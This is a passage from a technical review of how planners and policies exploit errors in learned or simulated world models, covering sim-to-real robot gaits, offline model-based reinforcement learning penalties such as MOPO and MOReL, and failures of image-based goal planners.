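Mouret and colleagues used a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait was determined by just two numbers. This let them map all the possible gaits with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, or regions where the gaits carried the robot far. The real map seemed to have only one important peak, which overlapped with part of one simulated peak. A search that settled on one of the other simulated peaks would produce a gait that was excellent in simulation and very poor in reality. Simulated and real gaits matched well inside the overlap, so the simulator was still useful to anyone who knew which gaits it predicted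 accurately.

Nobody could map a more complicated robot in this way, so the method learns from about ten real trials:

1. The search breeds 40 gaits at a time for 200 generations in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, the robot tries out the gait that differs most from the others, and the researchers measure how far its real path departs from the simulated one.
3. For every other gait, the program estimates this mismatch from the trials so far, giving more weight to those with similar simulated behaviour. It compares the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
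4. The search favours gaits that score well on both simulated distance and predicted match. At the end, the researchers choose the longest-travelling gait whose predicted match exceeds a threshold they have set.

Predicting a mismatch between simulation and reality can be much easier than predicting the robot's movement. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A model can learn to predict a mismatch for any gait in which the body rises above a certain height, without learning the physics of bouncing.

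The chosen gaits walked almost as far on the real robot as in simulation (see the first section), while gaits found by searching on simulated distance alone averaged only 0.41 m in reality, with a standard deviation of 0.43 m across runs. The method also beat the alternatives that the team tried on the real robot. Fine-tuning the gait that won in simulation with ten steps on the robot helped, but the results were still much worse than the method's. Searching directly on the robot with 20 trials also gave shorter distances, as did using real trials to predict the distance itself.

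The test was a forgiving one, with only two numbers to choose and many good gaits available. The method also gave up some performance, since the best gait on the real robot covered about 1.5 m. And the search now optimises against the predicted match as well, so it can exploit errors in that prediction, which rests on very few trials. The periodic real trials limit this, because each one adds data from the region the search has reached. (A later section covers other ways to flag plans that a simulator cannot support.)

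### Walking and flying robots that transfer

Brooks's near certainty no longer holds for walking. Frey and colleagues describe training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to produce walking controllers and to teach robots to get up after a fall. A policy learns from thousands of hours of simulated experience and then works on the real robot without further training. The first big gains in robustness came with four-legged robots, and the same methods have since worked on many other body shapes. Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies that relied on simulation have also beaten human champions at drone racing.

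Better motor models, randomisation and online adaptation account for much of this, but the robots have also changed. Older legged robots had highly geared motors, with a lot of friction between motor and leg. Many newer ones use motors with low gear ratios, whose torque is nearly proportional to the electric current, so a simple motor model is more accurate. Designers also avoid relying on things that simulators reproduce badly. For example, most walking policies perceive the shape of the ground but receive no colour images. They output target positions for the joints, and a fast controller on the robot turns these into torques. Training often penalises large or jerky movements, which discourages motions that real motors cannot follow.

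Feedback probably matters as much as any of these. Mouret's team optimised a fixed gait that didn't adjust to what was happening to the robot, so an early slip threw off everything after it. A modern walking policy reads its sensors and corrects its movements roughly 50 to 200 times a second, so it can do well even though the simulator predicts any particular step imperfectly. Drones have a further advantage because they touch nothing in flight, so the contact errors that affect other robots hardly arise.

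These successes also come after repeated testing on real robots. The general recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. A published walking policy may therefore have gone through several such rounds, so its success is weaker evidence that the first plan from a new simulator will work.

*AGILE* (2026), a training system for humanoid robots, produced policies for five tasks, including standing up and dancing, and all five worked on real robots. During development, the main causes of failure were errors in the motor and contact models and policies that moved too aggressively for real motors. The team dealt with these through randomisation and penalties on aggressive movements. But it had no motion-capture system, so it judged the real robots by watching them and took its precise tracking scores from a second simulator.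 Testing in a second simulator can reveal that a policy exploits a quirk of the first one's code, but not that it relies on a wrong assumption both simulators share.

### What still fails to transfer

The remaining failures occur mostly at points of contact. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues) shows policies from established simulation training failing at four real tasks: inserting a peg, fitting a table leg, and walking on four legs on a slippery slope and on foam. Walking policies that can handle rough ground can still fail when the surface is slippery or gives way. A small error in the contact forces can determine whether the peg goes in.

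To address this, they take a world model trained on simulated data and update it with 15 to 30 minutes of real experience. They retrain only the part that predicts the effects of actions. They leave the parts that judge how promising a situation is unchanged, because a peg closer to the hole is better both in the simulator and in reality. Performance improved on all four tasks, whereas the other adaptation methods they tried made little progress or made the robot worse.

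Engineers also cannot yet guarantee that a walking policy is safe. Frey and colleagues note that robots can now do much more than anyone can formally verify, partly because a robot's sensors never reveal the full state of its surroundings. In their view, walking policies lack a sense of what the ground is made of. Loose stones and a solid step may have the same shape, and a robot that perceives only shape will plan the same footstep for both.

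## Policies learned from recorded data alone

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and may not try anything out before its final test. The engineers in the previous section, by contrast, could test a policy on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. The offline approach appeals to people who work where trial and error is dangerous. The sepsis model in a later section also learned from records alone.

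Researchers often compare methods on D4RL, a benchmark that includes simulated bodies walking or running in the MuJoCo physics engine. The hopper has one leg, the walker has two, and the halfcheetah is a flat running figure. For each body, the benchmark supplies recordings of policies at different skill levels: random, medium, mixed (the whole history of an agent in training) and medium-expert. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In these tests, MuJoCo represents the real world, and the simulator is the world model that the agent learns from the recordings.

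Model exploitation is worst when policies are learned from recorded data alone. The first three Dreamer agents kept correcting their world models with new data from live play. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that this correction doesn't happen offline, so an overrated plan stays overrated however long the search continues. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies inside a learned model without any safeguards. The policies improved in the real environment at first, but on three of the four bodies they quickly got worse after a few hundred rounds of training.

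### Short rollouts from real states

The first defence keeps rollouts short, so that errors have little time to build up. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, called their version model-based policy optimization, or MBPO:

1. Train an ensemble, meaning several separate neural networks, to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action.
2. Pick a real state at random from the recordings. Let the current policy act from there in the world model for k steps, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
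3. Repeat this many times and pool the simulated steps.
4. Improve the policy on the pool, collect new real experience with it, and start again.

A hopper trial lasts up to 1,000 steps, but the best schedule used rollouts of only 1 step at first and 15 at the end. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, although they produced worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the predicted and actual returns of the trained hopper policy agreed closely, and on other bodies the model tended to underestimate the return. (A later section covers the theory of how far ahead to plan.)

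A policy trained on 15-step rollouts must still take account of what happens afterwards, so MBPO also trains a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Each update moves that estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which is usually discounted by about 1% and may itself be wrong.

MBPO collects new experience in step 4, so it is not an offline method. Yu and colleagues left out that step and ran MBPO on fixed recordings, then added a penalty.

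### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Their method, MOPO, changes the reward that the policy receives in the world model. For an action a in state s, it becomes

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where r is the predicted reward, u estimates how wrong the model might be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each network in the ensemble predicts a range of outcomes, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of them gives as u. Many later methods use ensemble disagreement instead, the spread among the networks' predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this penalty as a standard way to keep a model from inventing profitable outcomes in unfamiliar territory.

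If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return never exceeds its actual return. The model can underestimate the actual return by at most the policy's total penalty, and subtracting the penalty leaves the penalised return at most twice that amount too low. MOPO picks the policy with the highest penalised return, so the chosen policy's actual return is at least that of any alternative, minus twice the alternative's total penalty. The policy that made the recordings should have a small penalty, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

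But the guarantee depends on u, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate has no guarantee. They chose it because it worked well enough in experiments.

### Ending the rollout

Kidambi and colleagues developed MOReL at about the same time, with a stricter rule. It trains four networks and finds the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. Below the threshold, MOReL applies no penalty. In the tests, the return in this pessimistic model tracked the actual return and never rose far above it.

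Consider two ten-step gaits. The familiar gait has a predicted reward of 3 at every step and an uncertainty of 0.2. The unfamiliar one starts in the same way, but after four steps it breaks into a leap that the recordings don't contain. Each of the last six steps then has a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 4. Suppose that MOReL's threshold is 1 and its stopping state costs 5 per step:

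| Scoring rule | Familiar gait | Unfamiliar gait |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return, no penalty | 30 | 48 |
| MOPO with λ = 0.5 | 29 | 35.6 |
| MOPO with λ = 1 | 28 | 23.2 |
| MOReL | 30 | −18 |

The choice changes when λ reaches about 0.79. The recordings don't show whether the robot would fall at the first leap or complete it. The stronger penalty gains 18 points if the robot would have fallen and earned only 12 in total, but loses 15 if the leap would have worked and the gait would have earned 45.

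MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy pass briefly through states where the learned model is uncertain, if the reward beyond them is large enough. MOReL doesn't allow this, which protects better against large rewards that exist only in the model but also prevents brief risks that are worth taking.

### Scores in 2020 and since

In 2020, Yu and colleagues found that MOPO, which uses the penalty, beat MBPO, which doesn't, on 11 of 12 datasets. On the halfcheetah's medium-expert recordings, the score rose from 9.7 to 63.3, although it varied widely between training runs. The exception was the hopper's medium-expert recordings, where the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. A policy trained only to imitate those recordings scored 111.9.

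Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list later scores for the same 12 combinations of body and skill level, using version 2 of the datasets. They include MOBILE, a newer penalty method. The averages are:

| Method | In the 2020 papers | In the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| World model without a penalty (MBPO) | 23.5 | – |
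| MOPO | 36.7 | 70.3 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | – |
| MOBILE | – | 80.0 |

In 2020, planning in a world model without safeguards scored no better on average than imitating the recorded behavior. The later scores are much higher, but not all of the gain comes from better methods. MOPO's average nearly doubled between the two lists, and even plain imitation improved by 11 points.

The recordings also limit what any method can achieve. MOBILE's average score is 112 on the medium-expert datasets but 30 on the random ones. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the recordings don't include the situations a good policy would reach, no offline method can guarantee a near-optimal result.

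Some newer methods drop the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests one called NEUBAY on 33 datasets. NEUBAY roughly matched the leading cautious methods overall and set new best scores on seven datasets. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) keeps a cautious approach, training the policy to withstand errors in the predicted dynamics. It reports the best average score on D4RL among the methods it compares.

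Penalties are also used outside the benchmark. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

### Failure in a perfect simulator

Model errors are not the whole problem, since a method can fail even with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the true MuJoCo dynamics and left everything else unchanged. With no model error, all the uncertainty penalties fell to zero. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the score dropped from 112.6 to 6.1, and on five of the nine datasets tested, the final score was below 20.

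The cause is the short rollouts. Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts ten steps. Some states are ten steps from the nearest recorded state, so the policy can reach them only at the end of a rollout. The policy never acts from these states, so training never updates their estimated values. But the update for the previous state uses those values as though they were reliable.

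Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach states" for states whose value estimates are untrained. If the estimate for one of these states happens to be too high, it raises the estimate for the state before it, then the one before that. The policy learns to head for edge-of-reach states, which brings more of them into the training data, and the estimates grow without limit.

Two further findings support this explanation. Rewards would have had to reach around 100 million to explain the exploding values, but the predicted rewards in the team's D4RL runs stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. The same collapse occurred in a simple task the team built, in which a point moves around a plane. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

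This failure resembles model exploitation because a search again favours options whose estimated value is too high. But the error here is in the value function, and improving the simulator can make the result worse. The penalties had worked partly by accident, because a learned model tends to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie.

As a remedy, Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most for states that training never updates, so using the lowest removes most of the overestimation. RAVL scored 107.2 on the hopper's medium-expert data with the true dynamics and 110.1 with a learned model. Its average over all 12 datasets with learned models was 77.3, close to MOBILE's.

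Sims and colleagues note that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, which leaves edge-of-reach states as the main problem. On a task that is harder to model, model errors and edge-of-reach states could both cause problems, and RAVL could be combined with an uncertainty penalty.

NEUBAY uses longer rollouts to reduce the weight of the value estimate at the end. With a 1% discount per step, that estimate keeps 90% of its weight after ten steps, 53% after 64, and less than 1% after 512. NEUBAY commonly uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, and the versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values. Longer rollouts give model errors more time to build up, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement gets too high, but without the penalty that MOReL applies.

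### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is useful only if it rises where the model is wrong. Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake and therefore agree.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement among predictors reveals their errors, using a world model that predicts from images how a pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

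The predictors received the pusher's speed as a number but had to infer the block's motion from images, and they made little use of how the block had responded. None of them detected the slippery floor, so it did not make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Their evidence comes from one task and three lightly trained predictors, and they changed the environment rather than the plan.

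*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness for unfamiliar actions in five image-based predictors. Disagreement ranked their errors well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, with a correlation of 0.678. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. This weakness is serious because a penalty is most needed away from familiar behaviour.

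*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports contrary evidence from walking and running tasks. Ensemble disagreement was 13 times larger on hopper tasks outside the training range than on those inside it, and four times larger on a set of cheetah tasks. The system summarises recordings from each task and gives the summary to the ensemble, so a change in the task can change the networks' input. This probably explains much of the difference from the slippery-floor case, where the predictors did not use the relevant evidence.

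### Choosing the penalty without real tests

In the two-gait example, the choice of gait depended on whether λ was above or below 0.79. MOPO's theory gives a value for λ, but only if the uncertainty estimate meets the conditions of the guarantee. In practice, Yu and colleagues leave λ to the user, and MOReL's threshold also needs tuning. The obvious way to choose either one, as with the temperature in Doom, is to compare several values in real trials, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

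*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) argues that researchers should count the trials they use to choose a policy. Someone who picks the best of 20 settings by testing each one has used 20 real evaluations, even if the training data never changed. In the paper's analysis of published results, the preferred method of two switched once the number of evaluations allowed reached eight. A hospital or factory that can run only one trial may therefore need a different method from the one at the top of a benchmark table.

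A penalty weight that works across many tasks would reduce the problem. *Dream-MPC* scales its penalty to the size of the predicted values and uses a weight of 0.01 for all its tasks. However, its world model learned by interacting with the environment, so this is weak evidence that a fixed weight would work offline.

### Good plans that pessimism rejects

Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to show how caution can make an agent miss a better option. The first machine pays out half the time and is the only one played in the recorded data. Their ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first, so if the penalty for uncertainty is strong enough, the agent will always play the first, even if the second pays out every time.

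NEUBAY treats each network in the ensemble as a possible version of the world and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. On the slot machines, such a policy tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Ni and colleagues find this approach most useful when the recordings are poor, because the policy then has more to gain by departing from the recorded behavior.

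But the agent has to experiment after deployment. That is harmless with a slot machine and may be acceptable for a robot that can recover from a stumble. It doesn't suit a treatment proposal that a doctor must accept or reject for one patient, because the experiment would be that patient's treatment.

Penalised agents can still find new behaviour. Yu and colleagues gave MOPO recordings of a halfcheetah running and rewarded it for jumping as well as running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 points under the new reward, the unpenalised agent averaged 2,971, and MOPO averaged 4,017. The penalty allows new plans when the model can predict each step with some confidence.

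### Restricting the model to where it is reliable

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, propose a framework that separates two reasons to stop a rollout: it has entered a region where the networks disagree too much about the next step, or many small uncertainties have added up, even though no single step was uncertain enough to cause concern. These rules let each rollout continue for as long as its own predictions remain usable, whereas a limit on length applies equally to all rollouts.

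The framework also changes how the model makes predictions. MBPO picks a network at random for each step, so disagreement between the networks looks like randomness in the world. A rollout method called Infoprop instead combines the networks' predictions, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and keeps a running total of the information lost through disagreement. It ends the rollout when this total reaches a limit.

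With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. But the robot collected new data between rounds of training, so the result doesn't show that the method would work equally well on fixed recordings. The stopping rules also rely on disagreement among the networks, so they would miss an error that all the networks share.

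In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues let the model generate a whole rollout, then discard it if disagreement is unusually high at too many steps. They also reward the agent for exploring uncertain places in the live environment. In a driving simulator, their agent travelled 502 m on average, compared with 391 m for Dreamer 3, but its crashes were more severe, with an intensity of 3,064 against 2,449.

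### Repairing the model with human judgements

The offline defences described so far all use only the information in the recordings. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) adds people's sense of what is physically possible. A person who could not steer a robot through a maze can still see that it should not pass through a wall.

RENEW finds places where the ensemble disagrees and generates pairs of short simulated clips there. A labeller chooses the more realistic clip in each pair. Training then adjusts the world model to make the chosen clip more probable and the other less probable, and the process repeats in places where the ensemble still disagrees. Labellers must judge realism because, if they judged task performance, they might prefer a clip in which the robot reaches the goal by going through a wall, and their answers would strengthen the exploit.

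In ten-by-ten mazes, the original model predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised this to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the pairs came from random places. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random questions made it worse.

Each comparison carries little information, so training a model from scratch on comparisons alone takes many of them. In most of the test environments, such a model needed about a million comparisons to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. RENEW is more plausible as a way to repair a model that is already mostly right.

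In these tests, a program that knew the true rules supplied the labels instead of people, who might miss subtler errors such as a slightly wrong friction value. The environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks. The repair experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but not how much better a planner would do with the repaired model. RENEW mainly selects cases for labeling where the networks disagree, so it is unlikely to select one where they all make the same mistake.

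## Robot planners that imagine the result in pictures

A person can tell a robot what to do by giving it a photograph of the desired result, such as an open door. The planners in this section search for actions that lead to such a goal image. They need no hand-written reward, and their world models can learn from any recordings that pair camera images with actions. Unlike the offline methods in the previous section, which search during training, most visual planners search again for every new task, and each search is another chance to exploit errors in the model.

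### How the planner chooses

Some world models predict whole video frames. Others predict compressed codes, which spares them from drawing every pixel. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, study planners that use two models of the second kind, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. A general-purpose image network turns each camera image into a grid of 16 × 16 codes. From the current codes and a candidate sequence of actions, the world model predicts the codes at the end of the sequence. A cost then compares this prediction with the goal:

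cost = (distance between predicted and goal image codes)² + 0.1 × (distance between predicted and goal states of the robot)²

A low cost corresponds to a high predicted return. To find a sequence with a low cost, the planner uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random, using a bell curve for each action.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest cost.
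4. Give the bell curves the average and spread of those ten, and return to step 1.

Each round concentrates the search around the best candidates from the previous round. If an error in the world model makes one candidate look good, the next round will contain more candidates like it. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates, the robot carries out the average sequence.

### Search failures and scoring failures

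A plan can fail because the planner never tried a sequence that works, or because it scored a sequence that doesn't work better than one that does. Jia and colleagues call these search failures and scoring failures. To tell the two apart, they create tasks with known solutions by cutting a short clip from a demonstration, making its final frame the goal, and keeping the recorded actions as the solution. If the known solution scores better than every candidate the planner tried, the failure is a search failure, because the planner would have chosen that solution if it had tried it. Otherwise, it is a scoring failure.

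On PushT, in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM). On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, every failure was a scoring failure. In one of these failures, the arm was supposed to open a door, but the door stopped halfway in the simulator. The world model had predicted that the planner's actions would open it, so a person who checked the predicted result before approving the plan would have seen an open door.

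To find out what was wrong with the scoring, the researchers executed the plans and computed each plan's cost from both the predicted outcome and the real one. They then measured how well the cost separated successful plans from failed ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan scores better than a randomly chosen failed one, so perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. On Meta-World, the AUROC was 0.94 using real outcomes but only 0.54 using predictions. Distance to the goal was therefore a good measure of success, and the errors were in the predictions.

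The predictions look even worse when used to compare plans for the same task. The successful plan had a lower cost than the failed one in 98% of pairs when the cost was computed from real outcomes, but in only 25% when it was computed from predictions. Random guessing would have ranked about half of the pairs correctly. The result was probably worse than chance because the planner selected plans with low predicted costs, which were low partly because of the model's errors. The typical predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was zero, and 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

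The same pattern appeared in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with two world models trained on recordings of real robots. AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.97 to 0.38 for the other. But these tasks mostly tested whether the arm could reach a position, and an arm that stood still solved 69 of the 90.

### When a larger search helps

Jia and colleagues give a bound that helps explain the difference between the two kinds of failure. Suppose the planner chooses from a fixed set of N candidates, and the prediction errors average zero, are unrelated to the real costs and vary no more than a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the real cost of the chosen plan then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

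2σ√(2 ln N),

which is about 8.5σ for 9,000 candidates. If σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, the planner must choose a nearly optimal candidate, and it can fail only if the set contains no good ones. If σ is large, the bound guarantees very little. The cross-entropy method doesn't use a fixed set, so the bound is only a guide to its behaviour.

The researchers tested two changes to the search. One used four times as many candidates. The other replaced 100 of the first 300 random candidates with action sequences from demonstrations that began and ended in similar positions:

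| Test and world model | Scoring failures in the normal search | Solved by the normal search | Solved by a search four times larger | Solved by a search started from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 5 of 34 | 62 of 96 | 70 | 80 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 5 of 28 | 68 of 96 | 70 | 79 |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM | all 67 | 45 of 112 | 43 | 88 |
| Meta-World, JEPA-WM | all 85 | 27 of 112 | 34 | 72 |

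On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved rose only from 27 to 34, which could easily be chance. Starting the search from demonstrations reached predicted costs as low as the normal search did, and with DINO-WM it solved nearly twice as many tasks. A low predicted cost was a good sign that a plan would work only when the plan stayed near the demonstrated movements.

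*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes one PushT scene in which a plan succeeded after the planner had improved it four times but failed after twelve improvements, even though its score was better. The block's final position and angle were similar both times, but success also required the pusher to end in the right place.

When a world model's rankings are unreliable, planning without the model can work better. On 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 closest demonstrated sequences and executed the result without using a world model. This solved 127 tasks, while using a world model to choose among the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. But averaging depends on having many demonstrations and knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Without the hand's goal position, averaging solved only 13 tasks. It also fails when the path must be precise. In tasks where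 the agent has to go through a door in a wall, the demonstrations reach the door at different times, and their average solved 3 of 64 tasks, compared with 59 for a search started from demonstrations.

### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

The Meta-World tasks in these tests were short clips, so a rollout could reach the goal. When goals are more distant, the planner's scores can mislead it even if the predictions are perfect. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the world model with the Meta-World simulator, which made every prediction exact. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored candidate plans by how close the hand and the objects came to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A learned world model succeeded 40% of the time at the longer distance,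 so better predictions would have made almost no difference there.

Distance to a goal does not always reflect progress towards it, because a gripper may have to move away from the target position to pick something up. If the rollout ends during this detour, a good candidate plan can look no better than a poor one.

This also limits how much replanning can help. In model predictive control, the robot executes only the first step of its plan, takes a new camera image and plans again. Alrasheed and colleagues compared this with planning from the first image alone, in 320 simulated episodes that needed roughly 16 to 53 steps each:

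| Rollout and target | Success without new images | Success with replanning after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, final goal | 23% | 30% |
| Thirty steps, final goal | 36% | 52% |
| Five steps, subgoals five steps ahead | – | 76% |

Replanning gives each search an accurate starting point, but it doesn't fix a cost function that cannot distinguish good candidates from poor ones. It helped more when the rollout was long enough to reach the goal. The thirty-step rollouts in the table took six times as much computation as the five-step version, but when limited to the same computation, they still reached 47% with replanning. Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which the model could rank actions reliably.

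In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found a related mismatch, in which a planner may score the state at the end of a rollout even though the robot will replan long before reaching it. Scoring the state at the moment of replanning instead was enough to repair performance on PushT and a simple navigation task.

The codes can also distort the distance. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two goals looks closer. Suppose a code has two numbers, the gripper's position and the cube's. Multiplying the gripper's number by 100 loses no information, and a predictor can adjust for this and remain exact. But the distance to the goal will then depend almost entirely on the gripper's position.

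One remedy is to learn an estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. Sommer and Schilling tested this in a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, where a goal just behind the wall can look close but take many steps to reach. For goals 100 steps away, the learned estimate raised a cross-entropy planner's success rate from 13% to 73% with one world model, but with another the rate fell from 52% to 49%.

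### Failures that the model turns into successes

Sommer and Schilling also replaced the cross-entropy method with a neural network that learns how to improve plans and needs only nine rollouts per decision. They examined episodes where this planner failed at a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube. With one of the world models, the arm missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. More search could not have corrected this, because the model predicted the same result for the missed grasp as for a good one.

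In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use "optimism bias" to mean the tendency to predict success for actions that should fail. They altered the actions or instructions in recorded robot tasks so that the task should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or moving the arm too far. Twelve video models then predicted what would happen, and automated judges checked whether each predicted video showed the failure. The judges agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time. Nine of the models showed the failure in fewer than half of the cases, and the lowest-scoring model showed it in 12.8%.

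Wan 2.1 had the highest score, 87.2%, but this doesn't mean it understood the altered actions. In an earlier test with human judges, its videos were often so poor that it could hardly have produced a recognisable success.

Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data, which is mostly successful demonstrations because people who collect robot data often discard the failures. They describe a model's prediction as the product of how likely an outcome is given the opening scene and how well it fits the action. Suppose similar scenes in the recordings ended in success 50 times as often as in failure, and in the model a weak grip fits failure only ten times better than it fits success. Success is then still five times as likely as failure, so about five in six predicted videos will show the robot succeeding.

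Further training on demonstrations gave results consistent with this explanation. A two-billion-parameter DreamDojo model improved from completing 14% of normal tasks to 92%, while the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Part of that fall may reflect greater competence, since a model that rarely shows any task succeeding will also show fewer false successes. A larger DreamDojo model improved just as much on normal tasks, but the share of failures it preserved stayed at 12.8%.

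Yang and colleagues also did not execute the altered actions, which they had designed to fail, so a few might have succeeded. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), which tries to fix this insensitivity to failure, adds a step that checks outcomes by executing the actions.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and measured outcomes for existing robot policies. The study looked for small changes to a scene that sharply changed a policy's success rate, then ran the policy inside seven world models. The models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A model that always predicted failure would also understate such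 changes, so the 400 understated comparisons show insensitivity to the scene rather than optimism. Either fault is serious for someone deciding whether a plan will still work when the bottle is at a different angle.

### Retraining on the planner's own failures

If the recordings contain few missed grasps, an obvious remedy is to add some. Sommer and Schilling ran their trained planner in the simulator and trained the world model further on those runs, including the failures. They then retrained the planner inside the corrected model. Success on the cube task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the LeWorldModel world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, PLDM. The PLDM result took two rounds of retraining.

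An arm that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of the episodes. The planner's share of the remaining 44 percentage points rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM. False grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, but Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that the planner can still exploit errors and that they cannot yet say when it will. The reported comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the failures from that of the extra training.

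*World Action Planner* (2026) trains a world model on simulated data and then on just ten failed runs of a real robot. The model still correctly predicted a successful placement of an object, but this is one illustrated case and gives little idea of how often such predictions are right.

### Planners whose predictions held up

*Dream-MPC* provides the main contrary evidence. Its predicted and actual returns differed little when a simulated two-link arm had to swing itself upright. The arm has only one motor, but the paper rates the task as hard because the motion is chaotic. This version of the planner had no uncertainty penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the result.

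*Dream-MPC*'s planner starts from a trained policy, considers five candidate plans and adjusts each once. This takes 75 predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same tests. A smaller search has fewer chances to find an error in the world model, but it probably matters more that the world model kept learning from the agent's own attempts. Sommer and Schilling's planner also uses few rollouts, yet it exploited its world model because it had trained against a fixed copy.

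A world model can also help by choosing among plans that another system proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues used a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. At each step, the policy proposed eight action sequences, and the world model picked the one that came closest to a nearby subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room for improvement, choosing with the world model achieved 82% of the gain from choosing with the simulator itself. The world model could not help on tasks with new objects or movements, because nearly all of the policy's proposals were poor.

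This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding, described in the first section, that a world model ranked ordinary plans better than plans found by searching against it. But it seems to conflict with one of Jia and colleagues' results. When DINO-WM chose among 30 demonstrated sequences for each new Meta-World task, it solved 50% of the tasks, barely more than the 45% solved by choosing at random. Each choice covered a whole 30-step clip, with no chance to make corrections along the way. Alrasheed and colleagues chose again after every step and kept the target close, which may explain why their world model did better.

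### Does missing data explain the errors?

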